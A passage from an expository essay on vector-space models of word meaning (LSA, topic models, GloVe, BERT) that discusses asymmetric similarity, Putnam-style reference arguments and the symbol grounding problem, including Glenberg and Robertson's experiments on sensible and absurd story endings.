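*Asteroid* occurs only in the space topic, so the probability of *belt* after *asteroid* is .02. *Belt* is equally likely to come from either topic, so the probability of *asteroid* after *belt* is half of .02, or .01. The model is therefore asymmetric. It also allows *asteroid* to be associated with *belt*, and *belt* with *buckle*, without associating *asteroid* with *buckle*, because the probability of *buckle* is .005 after *belt* but 0 after *asteroid*.

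With 1,700 topics, the model also predicted individual associations better than LSA. The most common human response had a median rank of 18 among the model's 4,470 candidates, compared with 31 for LSA. But much of its success on the other tests could be due to word frequency, as a comparison with frequency alone makes clear:

| | LSA cosine | Topic model | Word frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|
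| direction of the asymmetry predicted correctly | no prediction | 79.8% | 79.4% |
| correlation with people on each word's number of links | .10 | .49 | .53 |

Common words are easier to think of, so people may say *beer* after *keg* partly because *beer* is common. Tversky had mentioned this explanation for why *leopard* brings up *tiger* more often than the reverse. The asymmetries in word association are therefore strong evidence that a cosine alone can't model the association task, but weaker evidence that the meanings are asymmetric.

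### Later vectors

Word2vec and GloVe learn from far more text than LSA did, but researchers usually compare their vectors by cosine too. Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation*, gave them a chance to escape the limits of distance by turning the vectors into probabilities:

P(b | a) = exp(b · a) / Σ exp(w · a)

Here b · a is the sum of the products of the two vectors' entries, and the denominator sums over every word w. The probability of *b* given *a* can now differ from the probability of *a* given *b*.

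This helped some models with asymmetry more than others. The researchers took 7,096 pairs in which each word brought up the other, and calculated the ratio of the association strengths in the two directions. The largest GloVe model's ratios had a rank correlation of .48 with the human ones, and the largest word2vec model's had .20. The topic model scored .49, although it learned from about 8 million words and GloVe from 6 billion.

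The probabilities did not solve the problem with the triangle inequality. Whenever *a* strongly predicted *b* and *b* strongly predicted *c*, word2vec and GloVe never gave *c* a low probability after *a*. The topic model did, and so did simple co-occurrence counts from the same text. Since those counts reproduced the human pattern, the problem is not a lack of information in the text.

The topic model was not better overall. GloVe's largest version gave the most common human response a median rank of 11, compared with 23 for the topic model. Because of a programming error, Nematzadeh and colleagues tested only one group of settings when they trained GloVe themselves.

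### The choice-rule reply

The obvious defence of spatial models is that producing an association requires people to choose one word from many as well as measure a distance. Jones, Gruenenfelder and Recchia (2018) write in *In defense of spatial models of semantic representation* that "cosine is not what people do with a memory representation".

They had presented the argument at a conference seven years earlier, in *In Defense of Spatial Models of Lexical Semantics* (2011). There they combined vectors with a rule that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959, in which each possible response competes with the others:

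P(response | cue) = cos(cue, response) / sum of the cue's cosines with all candidates

*Stork* brings *baby* to mind much more often than *baby* brings *stork* to mind. In BEAGLE, the model that builds its vectors from random ones, *baby* is the 22nd-closest word to *stork*, but *stork* is the 9,279th-closest to *baby*. Suppose, using invented figures, that their cosine is .4 and that the candidates' cosines add up to 4 for *stork* and 16 for *baby*. The rule then gives *baby* a probability of .4/4 = .10 after *stork*, and *stork* a probability of .4/16 = .025 after *baby*. The probabilities differ, even though the distance is symmetric, because *baby* has more close competitors.

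With this rule, BEAGLE and a simple measure of how often two words share a document both predicted the direction of asymmetric associations about as well as the topic model. BEAGLE's spread of neighbours also came close to the human spread. LSA did no better than chance on asymmetry, and its spread of neighbours matched the human spread even less well than before. Jones and colleagues found this puzzling and suspected that adjusting the rule would help.

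They questioned whether association data can test the triangle inequality at all. Even if nobody answers *buckle* to *asteroid*, the two words may still have some similarity. They therefore kept only triples in which people had produced all three associations. In these triples, the link between the first and third words tended to be stronger when the links between the first and second and between the second and third were stronger (a correlation of .42). I agree that a zero in the norms is a crude measure, but leaving out the zeros also removes *asteroid*–*belt*–*buckle* and every case like it, so the result can't show that such violations don't occur.

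The reply does show that meanings could be stored as points, but Griffiths and colleagues had already conceded this. They wrote that Tversky had argued against treating similarity as a direct function of distance, and that a sufficiently creative measure could produce all three patterns from a space. They had tried one, multiplying LSA's vectors without dividing by their lengths. This removed the limit set by the triangle inequality and predicted associations slightly better than the cosine, though it gave common words too many neighbours.

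But accepting the reply means giving up the simple claim that closeness in the space is the similarity people judge. The asymmetry comes from competition between responses, so the theory has to include the rule as well as the vectors. This makes the theory harder to test, because either part may have caused a failure. Jones and colleagues blamed the rule's settings when LSA failed, but credited the combination for BEAGLE's success. The rule also doesn't directly explain Tversky's ratings, because the students saw both countries and didn't have to come up with a response word.

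Landauer and Dumais remarked that weighting dimensions by context would allow asymmetry, which could account for the ratings. If the first country determined which dimensions mattered most, comparing China with North Korea would use different weights from comparing North Korea with China. *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (2024) offers a similar explanation of Tversky and Gati's results. Someone who sees China first may think of its size and economy, which a smaller country doesn't share.

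### Similar in what respect?

The weight people give a feature can change with the comparison. William James observed in 1890 that a gas flame is similar to the moon because both give light, and the moon is similar to a ball because both are round. A flame and a ball share neither property. The similarity does not carry over from the flame to the ball because *similar* refers to brightness in the first comparison and shape in the second. Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that a feature's weight depends on the context and the task, so there is no single answer to how similar two things are.

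Even the order of a comparison can change which aspect people consider. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017), about 50 people rated how alike the relations in two word pairs were, and about 50 others rated them in the opposite order. Some ratings differed significantly between the two orders. People who see *hairdresser*–*comb* before *pitcher*–*baseball* may think that each person handles the object. Those who see *pitcher*–*baseball* first may think of a pitcher as a player with a special role in baseball, a kind of role that a hairdresser does not have in relation to a comb.

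Ambiguous words are an extreme case, because the context changes what the word stands for. LSA gives *fly* a single vector, which lies near *insect* even when the sentence is about baseball. Averaging it with the vectors of the other words in the sentence can help, but the vector itself doesn't record that the word has two senses. A topic model does so to some extent. Given *bank* alone, it assigns high probability to both the finance and countryside topics, and when *stream* follows, the countryside topic becomes much more likely.

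Griffiths and colleagues tested this difference against reading times from a 1992 study by Sara Sereno and her co-authors. When a sentence used an ambiguous word in its less common sense, such as *port* for the drink, people looked at the word for 281 milliseconds on average. Other readers saw the same sentences with a rare word such as *veal*, which took 287 milliseconds, or a common one such as *soup*, which took 257. In the topic model, the rare words were least expected, followed by the ambiguous words and then the common ones, which matches the order of the reading times. LSA's cosines put the ambiguous words farthest from their sentences, which wrongly implied that they would take longest to read. Multiplying the same vectors without dividing by their lengths gave roughly the right pattern, so the cosine was again partly responsible for the error.

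In *When does abstraction occur in semantic memory*, Jones (2018) compares models such as LSA to prototype theories of categories, which hold that people store one summary of a category such as birds. Researchers who study categories have come to favour exemplar theories, in which people remember individual birds. In an exemplar theory of words, people would store the occasions on which they met *bank* and build a meaning from the relevant ones whenever the word came up, so *bank* would have no fixed point in memory.

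Contextual models deal with much of the ambiguity because they give *bank* a different vector in each sentence. But the cosine between any two of these vectors is still the same in both directions, so it can't capture asymmetry. *Circles are like Ellipses, or Ellipses are like Circles?* (2020) therefore used BERT to estimate how likely one word is given another, based on thousands of contexts. The asymmetries in these probabilities correlated with those in human word-association data, while cosine similarity poorly reflected what BERT had learned.

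### Reading off one property at a time

If similarity depends on the respect, a researcher can specify the respect and ignore the rest of the vector. Semantic projection does this by drawing a line through the space from *small* to *large*, for example, and measuring how far along it each animal lies. The formula is

size = word · (*large* − *small*) / length of (*large* − *small*).

Suppose that the vectors are *small* (1, 1), *large* (4, 5), *safe* (1, 4) and *dangerous* (5, 1). The line for size then runs in the direction (3, 4) and the line for danger in the direction (4, −3), both with length 5. For *elephant* at (8, 4), size is (8 × 3 + 4 × 4) / 5 = 8. The invented vectors for three animals give these results:

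| | Vector | Size | Danger | Cosine with *elephant* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *elephant* | (8, 4) | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| *mouse* | (3, 4) | 5 | 0 | .89 |
| *scorpion* | (5, 0) | 3 | 4 | .89 |

The mouse and the scorpion have the same cosine similarity to the elephant. On the line for danger, the scorpion matches the elephant and the mouse is far away, but on the line for size, the mouse is closer to the elephant than the scorpion is.

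Gabriel Grand, Idan Blank, Francisco Pereira and Evelina Fedorenko tested the method in 2022 with GloVe vectors. They defined each end of a line by several words, such as *large*, *big* and *huge*, and compared the positions of animals, cities and other things along the line with people's ratings of properties such as size and danger. The positions agreed with the ratings for many, but not all, combinations of category and property. Word vectors therefore contain information about particular properties, which a single cosine combines into one number.

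The method is almost the reverse of Osgood's semantic differential, because it starts with vectors learned from text and recovers the scales. But someone still has to choose the scale, because the vectors don't determine whether size or danger matters when a person compares an elephant with a scorpion. A person deciding which of them will fit in a box knows to think about size.

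## Why a perfect fit to word-pair ratings would leave meanings undetermined

Asymmetric judgements, changing respects and ambiguous words all make it hard for a vector model to match people. A better model might overcome every one of these problems. Suppose that one does: it puts every pair of English words in exactly the order that people do, and the raters all understood their instructions. The following argument concludes that this success would still not make it a theory of word meaning:

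1. Ratings test only relations between words, namely how similar or related people judge each pair to be.
2. Representations that differ in other ways, including in what the words stand for, can yield exactly the same relations.
3. A theory of word meaning must also explain some of what those relations leave open, such as what each word applies to.
4. Therefore, a perfect fit to the ratings does not establish that a model is a theory of word meaning.

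On this argument, the model could still be right, but the ratings alone could not show that it is. Premise 1 needs little defence. People may draw on years of handling cups and mugs when they compare the two words, but the benchmark records only a number, and the model only has to reproduce that number.

### A table of ratings

A spreadsheet containing the 999 average ratings from SimLex-999 would fit the benchmark perfectly. Given *student* and *pupil*, it would return 9.40, and its rank correlation with the human ratings would be 1.0. Covering every pair of the 60,768 words in the original LSA would take about 1.85 billion ratings, but the spreadsheet would work the same way. A person who knew no English could use it to get a perfect score without knowing what *pupil* means.

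LSA has an advantage over a spreadsheet of the collected ratings because it computes its cosines from text. It can therefore predict ratings that nobody has collected, and it suggests how people might learn to make such judgements. But the spreadsheet fits the existing ratings better, so LSA's advantage must come from how it computes its numbers. That part of the theory needs its own evidence, such as data on how quickly children learn words.

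Turning the ratings into vectors would add nothing, as the vectors would fit the ratings well because they were derived from them. Multidimensional scaling, which Lund and Burgess used to map HAL's distances, also works on human judgements. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, mention psychologists who had built semantic spaces this way by 1973.

### Rotating the vectors

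Two sets of vectors can also contain different numbers and give identical cosines. Here are three invented vectors before and after a quarter-turn anticlockwise, which changes (x, y) into (−y, x):

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| *puppy* | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| *dog* | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| *wolf* | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

Every vector has length 1, so the cosine is simply the sum of the products:

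- *puppy* and *dog*: 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8 before, and 0 × (−0.6) + 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 after
- *dog* and *wolf*: 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 before, and (−0.6) × (−1) + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6 after
- *puppy* and *wolf*: 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 before, and 0 × (−1) + 1 × 0 = 0 after

The same is true for any number of words and dimensions. Let X be a table with one word vector in each row. Multiplying X by X′, the same table with its rows and columns swapped, gives the sum of the products for every pair of words, and these sums determine all the lengths and cosines. To rotate the vectors, one multiplies X by an orthogonal table Q, which means that QQ′ leaves anything it multiplies unchanged. Therefore

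(XQ)(XQ)′ = XQQ′X′ = XX′.

Suppose that the two numbers are scores for pleasantness and strength, like those on Osgood's scales. Before the rotation, the puppy is pleasant and the wolf is strong. Afterwards, the puppy has the wolf's old scores, and the wolf is very unpleasant but neither strong nor weak. The two descriptions of the animals differ, but they fit any set of similarity ratings equally well.

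This is only a small problem for LSA. Deerwester and colleagues did not interpret its dimensions, so a rotated version is arguably the same representation in another notation. Semantic projection also still works, because the line from *small* to *large* rotates with the other vectors. But a good fit can't support a theory in which each dimension has its own meaning.

Neuroscientists face a similar problem with representational similarity analysis. They measure the similarity between a brain's responses to each pair of images, do the same for a computer model, and correlate the two sets of similarities. In *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues explain that the method makes very different systems easy to compare. In a later version of the paper, they show how it can also mislead researchers about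 the systems' mechanisms, which may explain contradictory findings about primate vision and neural networks.

### Cats, cherries and quarks

The spreadsheet and the rotated vectors could still be different ways of recording the same meanings. The philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument goes further, because it changes what the words refer to. In *Realism and Reason* and later works, he argued that even if every sentence in a perfect scientific theory were true, that would not settle what its words refer to.

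In *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, Abbott and Hauser (1995) describe how we can reinterpret the words in a consistent set of sentences and keep every sentence true. We start with a collection of things that makes the sentences true, exchange those things for others or just shuffle them, and reinterpret every word to match. For example, if *Rex* referred to a cat named Tom instead of a dog named Rex, and *dog* applied to cats, "Rex is a dog" would still be true.

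Putnam also showed how to reinterpret words so that a sentence keeps the same truth value in every possible situation. He replaced *cat* and *mat* with two invented words, cat\* and mat\*, which apply to different things in different situations:

| Situation | cat\* applies to | mat\* applies to | "A cat is on a mat" | "A cat\* is on a mat\*" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees | true | true |
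| a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats | true | true |
| no cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks | false | false |

Quarks are subatomic particles, so a cherry can't be on one. The two sentences are true in exactly the same situations, even though cat\* often applies to cherries.

Glenberg and Robertson (2000), in *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, apply Putnam's argument to LSA and HAL. One pattern of relations between symbols can fit many sets of things, just as one set of equations can describe many physical systems. In the rotation example, *dog* is close to *puppy* and fairly close to *wolf*, while *puppy* and *wolf* are unrelated. *Drizzle*, *rain* and *flood* might fit the same pattern. Ratings also limit what words could refer to less than the sentences in Putnam's argument do, because ratings don't record whether any sentence is true.

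Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, traces the core of the argument to the mathematician M. H. A. Newman, who used it against Bertrand Russell in 1928. Putnam concluded that it makes no sense to suppose that a theory that passes every possible test might still be false. Lewis found this incredible and inferred that something besides the truth of our sentences must limit what words can refer to. Many philosophers think the limit is causal, so that *cat* refers to cats partly because cats led people to use the word. Lewis preferred a limit based on how natural a class is. Most of the classes one could define are arbitrary, like the class of cat\*s, but a few match real similarities and differences between things. On his view, words refer to the more natural classes unless there is good reason to interpret them otherwise. Van Fraassen (1997), in an article also titled *Putnam's Paradox*, notes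 that this solution requires classes to be real and to divide into natural and arbitrary ones.

Putnam had already answered that any account of such a limit is just more theory, whose sentences can be reinterpreted too. Lewis replied that the limit must actually hold, whether or not anyone's theory mentions it. If Lewis is right, words have fairly definite referents, but something outside the relations between words makes them definite. His reply therefore answers Putnam's argument but does not help anyone infer meanings from ratings.

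Abbott and Hauser point out that this difficulty arises in any semantic theory, because fixing when sentences are true does not fix what their words refer to. "Kim is taller than Sally" and "Sally is shorter than Kim" are true in the same situations, although *taller* and *shorter* differ in meaning. Abbott and Hauser add that formal semanticists don't try to explain where reference comes from, but take the referents of words as given and work out when sentences are true. Formal semantics still assigns a set of things to *cat*, even if it can't explain how the word acquired them. LSA does not, so its defenders have a weaker case for leaving reference unexplained.

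### What similarity of meaning leaves out

Lewis (1970) argued for something like premise 3 in *General Semantics*. At the time, some linguists explained a sentence's meaning by breaking it down into symbols called semantic markers. Lewis called the language of these symbols Markerese and compared the procedure to translating English into Latin. A person could know the translation without knowing when the English sentence would be true. "Semantics with no treatment of truth conditions is not semantics", he wrote. Word vectors are open to the same complaint, because they don't determine when a sentence such as "There is a dog here" is true.

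Lewis suggested asking what a meaning does and then finding something that does it. The meaning of a common noun determines which things it applies to in each possible situation, so he represented this part of the meaning as a function. Its input includes a possible world, a time, a place and a speaker, and its output is a set of things. For *dog*, the actual world and today's date give the set of dogs alive today. Lewis acknowledged that such functions don't capture all of meaning, because all logically true sentences would get the same one. He also set aside the question of how people come to use a particular language, so his proposal doesn't compete with LSA as psychology, but it does specify which things a word applies to, which a cosine leaves out.

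Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, argue that similarity of meaning can't replace sameness of meaning in a theory of meaning. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" is false if Nixon is only in a coma. Requiring only approximate truth doesn't solve the problem, because dogs are similar to cats, yet it isn't even roughly true that dogs are cats.

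Similarity is also a poor explanation of people's actions. People who want a diamond will not usually accept a zircon, even though the two look alike. A landscape with a hidden tiger may look much like one without a tiger. Fodor and Lepore remark that much of the purpose of thinking is to respond differently to similar situations.

Their argument about how word meanings combine is weaker. They claim that similarity, unlike sameness, does not carry over from a word to the sentences that contain it. Their example is that a cat is similar to a leopard because both are felines, and a leopard is similar to an explosion because both are dangerous, but a cat is not similar to an explosion. This shows only that similarity is not transitive, because they compare a sentence about a leopard with a separate sentence about an explosion, and neither contains the other. Their objection to explaining translation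 by similarity relies on the same argument, because a finite set of rules must build translations of infinitely many sentences from translations of words.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a more general objection in his 1972 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity". He, too, observed that similarity depends on the respect in which people compare things. At an airport, for example, a pilot may compare luggage by weight, while a passenger may compare it by destination.

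Counting all the properties that two things share cannot measure how similar they are. If every class of things counts as a property, any two things in a world of n things share 2ⁿ⁻² properties. With ten things, every pair shares 256, so by this count a cat is no more similar to a dog than to an explosion. Some properties must therefore count for more than others, which Goodman thought made similarity almost useless to philosophers. Tversky's formula, whose weights can change with the context, suggests that Goodman was too pessimistic, but Tversky had to take the properties as given. If people judge *dog* and *puppy* to be similar because of what they know about dogs and puppies, a theory of meaning needs to explain that knowledge as well as the judgement.

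### Is matching relations enough?

The psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman argued in 1970 that the relations among mental representations should match the relations among the things they represent. The representation of a square should be more like that of a rectangle than like that of a taste, but it need not be square. They called this match a second-order isomorphism. In their experiment, people compared the shapes of 15 American states and gave much the same judgements whether they saw outlines or only names.

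This view challenges premise 3, because a model that matches every relation would have done what a representation is supposed to do. It also explains why rotation is harmless. *The topology and geometry of neural representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) describes a similar benefit in neuroscience. A table of how much a brain's responses differ leaves out the roles of individual neurons, which helps researchers ignore quirks of particular brains that don't affect what those brains compute.

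Shepard and Chipman's experiment included the shapes of real states, whereas a word-pair benchmark compares a model only with people's judgements about words. A perfect score would therefore not show that the model's relations match those between things in the world.

The philosopher Paul Churchland based a theory of meaning on matching relations between concepts. In his state-space semantics, concepts are regions of a space, and concepts that lie close together are similar in content. In *Neurosemantics*, Churchland (2009) describes matching one person's concepts with another's in a way that preserves meaning as a perennial problem. Fodor and Lepore object that people's spaces may not have the same dimensions. One person's concept of Nebraska might include its distance from Guadalajara, while another person has never heard of that city. They also ask what gives the dimensions their meaning.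 If the dimension for redness gets its meaning from a causal connection with red things, the concept of a dog could get its meaning directly from a causal connection with dogs, and its position in the space would not be needed to explain that meaning.

Laakso and Cottrell compared spaces with different dimensions by using only the distances between points. They present HAL as an example of the same general view of meaning. To test their method, they trained small neural networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the samples in one of four formats. Three encoded measurements of light, and the fourth gave only each sample's number in a list sorted by colour. Laakso and Cottrell computed the distances between each network's internal responses to the samples and correlated them across networks. The correlations were above .87 for networks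 with the same format and above .8 across the three formats based on light. Correlations with networks that used the list numbers were somewhat lower. Networks with different inputs can therefore develop similar patterns of distances between their internal responses.

Fodor and Lepore reply that neural states can match without matching in meaning. Two people might agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, while one of them also thinks that rocks are more alive than turtles. Their concepts match on the dimensions they share, yet seem very different. This is a good objection to comparing only the shared dimensions. It is weaker against Laakso and Cottrell's measure, because someone who thought rocks were alive would probably also place them closer to animals, which would change the distances.

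A more serious limitation is that Laakso and Cottrell already knew which points to compare, because each point was a network's response to a known colour sample. Their method can measure how well two spaces match only after something outside the spaces has paired their points. *Anxiety about the internal*, a post on a philosophy blog, adds that similarity between patterns of neural responses does not specify what would make a representation true or false.

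### Can relations identify the right match?

Pairing words with things in advance may not be necessary. There are six ways to match three words to three things. If the cosines between the words are .8, .6 and 0, and the things have the same similarities, only one of the six ways preserves them. If exactly two of the cosines are equal, two ways do. There are 3,628,800 ways to match ten words to ten things, but a correct match has to preserve 45 cosines. In a large and irregular vocabulary, very few matches may come close to preserving all the cosines.

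Brett Roads and Bradley Love tested this idea in 2020. They compared vectors learned from text with vectors learned from which objects appear together in photographs. Matches between words and objects that better preserved the similarities within each set tended to pair more words with the right objects. In principle, a learner could work out much of the match without anyone pointing to an object and naming it. Landauer and Dumais had suggested a more modest version. As Glenberg and Robertson quote them, *rabbit* is already close to words such as *dog*, *furry* and *cute*, so it is "much less mysterious" that seeing a few rabbits while hearing the word could teach what it refers to.

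Similar methods can match one language with another. In 2018 Alexis Conneau and colleagues rotated English word vectors to fit Spanish ones without a dictionary, and found correct translations for about 80% of the test words. That same year, Anders Søgaard and colleagues reported that the method failed for English and Estonian, which are much less alike. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues translated vectors for whole texts from one model's space into another's without paired examples.

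These results are the best reply to premise 2, because they show that relations between words can contain a lot of information about what the words refer to. *Drizzle*, *rain* and *flood* could replace *puppy*, *dog* and *wolf* only because the example had so few words. In a full vocabulary, *dog* must also be related in the right way to *bone*, *leash* and *vet*, and no kind of weather is likely to fit all of those relations.

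But the reply only weakens premise 2. Researchers who align two systems start with both and assume they cover many of the same things. A perfect fit to ratings supplies only the system of words, and the second system has to come from cameras, eyes or some other contact with the world. Alignment also rules out strange referents such as cat\*s only if the second system groups things in natural ways, which is close to the limit Lewis proposed. And some words would remain almost interchangeable. In Putnam's example, a person who can't tell elms from beeches still uses *elm* to refer to elms and *beech* to refer to beeches, though the two words may have nearly the same relations to other words for that person.

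### Aiming at less than a full theory

Another response is that LSA and HAL do not have to explain all of meaning. In 2019 Fritz Günther, Luca Rinaldi and Marco Marelli argued that psychologists often criticise vector models because they confuse the theory with a particular implementation of it. A theory of what people learn from language can leave room for what they learn by seeing and touching things. This response denies that every theory of word meaning must meet the demand in premise 3, but the argument still applies to claims that these models explain all of meaning.

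*The Limits of Co-Occurrence* (Perfetti, 1998), an early review of such models, separates tools from theories in its subtitle. Perfetti welcomed new tools for studying large amounts of language as an important advance, but questioned whether spaces like those of LSA and HAL are psychologically real. The argument is not an objection to using them as tools.

The argument also doesn't affect Landauer and Dumais's conservative interpretation, that text contains much of the information needed for vocabulary tests, because this makes no claim about what else word meanings contain. The argument does apply to their radical interpretation, which treats the model as a possible theory of all human knowledge acquisition, because such a theory has to include what people know about dogs.

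A theory that aims only to explain how people judge similarity does not need premise 3, but a perfect fit is not enough evidence for it either. The spreadsheet of ratings also fits the ratings perfectly, and it does not explain how the raters arrived at them.

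## Reference and grounding: can word vectors say what words are about?

A learner who has both words and things can match many of the words to the things using relations alone. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described a learner who has only the words. In Glenberg and Robertson's version, a traveller lands in a foreign country and sees a sign in a language she doesn't speak. She has only a dictionary written entirely in that language. She looks up the first word on the sign and finds a definition made of other words she doesn't know, and looking those up leads only to more unknown words. However long she continues, she will never find out what the sign means.

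Harnad's symbol grounding problem is that symbols must connect to something other than more symbols if they are to mean anything to the person or system using them. LSA and HAL seem to have this problem, because their vectors record only how words relate to passages or to other words. Harnad granted that codebreakers sometimes decipher an unknown script, but they already speak a language and know what people tend to write about. A program that starts with only text lacks that experience.

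The grounding problem raises two questions, one about information and one about reference. The first is whether a model can predict, from text alone, what people know from seeing, touching and using things, such as that lemons are yellow. Experiments can answer this. The second is whether the word *lemon* stands for lemons at all in a model that has had no contact with them. Correct predictions don't settle this second question, because even a printed list of fruit colours, which has no understanding of lemons, can supply the right answer.

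### The Indexical Hypothesis

Glenberg and Robertson hold that people understand sentences by connecting them with possible actions. They borrow the psychologist James Gibson's idea of an affordance, which is something that an object allows a particular body to do. A chair affords sitting to a person but not to an elephant. It also affords protection from a snarling dog, but only to someone strong enough to lift it. According to their Indexical Hypothesis, a reader of "Jareb stood on the chair to change the light bulb" takes three steps:

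1. The reader connects, or indexes, each phrase to an actual object or to a perceptual memory of one. "The chair" might lead to a chair in the room, or to a remembered chair that keeps its look and shape.
2. The reader works out what those objects afford. A chair can support someone who needs to reach higher.
3. The reader fits the affordances together, or meshes them, with grammar as a guide. Grammar puts Jareb on the chair and not under it, and the result is something that a person could do.

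If Jareb turns out to be a pet fish, the third step fails and the sentence stops making sense. It also makes no sense for a man to dry his feet with his glasses, unless he is clowning around in a huge pair made of sponge. What the man can do depends on which object he has, even though the word *glasses* is the same for both.

The indexical hypothesis is much less precise than LSA. Glenberg and Robertson admit that they still have to explain how readers index phrases, derive affordances and mesh them. They had to judge for themselves which actions were possible.

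### The newspaper and the matchbook

To compare the hypothesis with LSA, Glenberg and Robertson wrote 18 short stories, each with alternative endings. In one, Mike is freezing in a strong wind and can't afford a scarf, so he buys something else to cover his face: a newspaper, a matchbook or a ski-mask. A newspaper would work and a matchbook would not, although people seldom write about using either as a scarf. Twenty-four students rated every ending from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible).

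To score each ending with LSA, Glenberg and Robertson averaged the vectors of the words in each sentence and took the cosine between the ending and the rest of the story. Landauer and Dumais had used the same kind of measure to predict how well people understand a text. Glenberg and Robertson chose the endings so that the endings' average cosines were almost equal.

The second experiment used each object in both a sensible and a senseless ending, because an object such as a matchbook might seem odd in any story. In one story, Kate is cleaning her kitchen after a party. She can reach up with a broom to get gum off a ceiling tile but not a floor tile, and the reverse is true when she scrapes off beer stains on her hands and knees. Forty students read 17 such stories, with only one ending each so that they could not compare endings.

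The third experiment, with 42 students, used verbs made from nouns. Lori's new table has one short leg, and she notices a pile of hardcover books. The story ends, "She booked the leg." In another story, she is searching frantically for a textbook when she bangs her leg on a chair, and the same sentence follows. Other endings used verbs that dictionaries don't list, such as *magazined* for swatting a fly with a rolled-up magazine. Here are the averages for all three experiments:

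| Experiment | Ending | LSA cosine with the story | Sensibility rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ordinary (*ski-mask*) | .43 | 6.10 |
| 1 | unusual but possible (*newspaper*) | .42 | 4.32 |
| 1 | unusual and impossible (*matchbook*) | .43 | 1.31 |
| 2 | possible | .31 | 5.34 |
| 2 | impossible | .30 | 2.25 |
| 3 | familiar verb in a new sense, story fits | .47 | 3.78 |
| 3 | familiar verb in a new sense, story doesn't fit | .46 | 2.29 |
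| 3 | new verb, story fits | .45 | 4.12 |
| 3 | new verb, story doesn't fit | .47 | 2.06 |

(The ratings for the first two experiments come from the students who judged sensibility before rating how easily they could imagine the scene. The other students' ratings were similar.)

The students easily told apart endings that LSA's cosines did not distinguish. They also understood the new verbs. When the story fitted, 96% of their paraphrases gave the intended meaning, compared with 99% for conventional verbs such as *slimed*.

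LSA did associate ski-masks with faces. The cosine with *face* was .46 for *ski-mask*, .06 for *newspaper* and .03 for *matchbook*. LSA could therefore distinguish familiar uses of objects from unfamiliar ones, but it could not distinguish which unfamiliar uses were possible.

The cosines also poorly predicted which endings of the same kind people would find more sensible. In the first experiment, none of the correlations with the ratings was significant. In the second, the cosines correlated .49 with the ratings of the impossible endings, but −.08 with those of the possible ones. In the third, the correlation for endings that fitted was −.55, which Glenberg and Robertson call the reverse of what LSA predicts. But this figure combines different kinds of verb, and conventional verbs had the highest ratings and the lowest average cosine (.33). That difference alone could produce a negative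 correlation.

Students' ratings of how easily they could imagine a scene predicted their sensibility ratings much better, with correlations between .67 and .96 in the first two experiments. Glenberg and Robertson take this as support for the Indexical Hypothesis, but the support is rather weak, because the same students gave both ratings and almost any theory would predict that an absurd scene is hard to imagine.

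These experiments show that a sentence can fit its context well by LSA's measure and still be absurd. They don't measure how often LSA would fail on ordinary text, because the cosines were equal by design and LSA could not have passed. Glenberg and Robertson's simplest example can be judged without knowledge of affordances. After a sentence about classical conditioning, LSA gives a cosine of .36 to "The procedure is based on pairing two types of stimuli". Replacing *stimuli* with *Pavlov* raises the cosine to .38.

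All these results concern LSA. Glenberg and Robertson drew the same conclusion about HAL without computing any HAL distances.

### Burgess's reply

Burgess (2000), in *Theory and operational definitions in computational memory models*, objected that the comparison was unfair because the models lacked the experience the test required. The students had handled newspapers and walked in the wind, while LSA had only processed a corpus. This is a reasonable complaint about the test, but it supports much of the critics' point, because if a model needs experience of newspapers and wind to judge Mike's plan, the text it had was not enough.

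Glenberg and Robertson had already answered a version of this objection. They argued that although the stories were new, words such as *newspaper* and *face* had their ordinary meanings, and people constantly use familiar words to describe new situations. A theory of meaning should therefore work for sentences unlike those in its corpus.

Burgess also objected, more convincingly, that a model of how memory represents words should not have to pass a test of how people process sentences. The cosine between two averages is a poor way to use word vectors for this purpose, and it can fail even if the vectors contain the necessary information. However, this objection is a better defence of HAL than of LSA because, as Glenberg and Robertson point out, Burgess had always called HAL a theory of word meaning only, while Landauer claimed that LSA also modelled how word meanings combine.

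Günther, Rinaldi and Marelli (2019), in *Vector-space models of semantic representation from a cognitive perspective*, suggest how vectors might handle new uses. Someone who learns that boxes for carrying pasta and curries are made of polystyrene could infer that polystyrene would also work for an umbrella. A model could make the same inference without processing a sentence about polystyrene umbrellas, because *polystyrene* occurs in similar contexts to *plastic* and other words for waterproof materials. The model would still need a way to give waterproofing more weight than, say, price when the topic is umbrellas.

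Glenberg and Robertson claimed that no system of ungrounded symbols could reliably separate sensible new combinations from senseless ones, even in principle. They argued that a program with enough facts would also justify absurd conclusions. For example, it could infer that Mike should buy a matchbook to cover his face, because a matchbook is cardboard, cardboard can be recycled into newsprint, and a sheet of newsprint can cover a face.

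Later evidence counts against this claim. In 2022 Cameron Jones and colleagues repeated the first experiment with several language models. GPT-3, which was trained only on text, distinguished possible from impossible actions, although it accounted for only about a third of the difference in people's ratings. GPT-3 is now many generations old, and current models would very probably do better. A system without perception can therefore make at least some of these distinctions. This answers the question about information, but not whether *newspaper* refers to newspapers in GPT-3.

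### Adding pictures to the table

Landauer and Dumais wrote that words "must touch reality at least occasionally", but suspected that people could infer most of what words refer to from other words.

They also suggested how LSA could include the few sightings of rabbits that a learner would still need. A researcher could add many photographs to the encyclopaedia table, one per column, some with rabbits and some without, and fill in the cells for *rabbit* and *hare* wherever the photograph shows a rabbit. LSA would then learn which photographs go with these words. Burgess and Lund made a similar suggestion for HAL in 1997.

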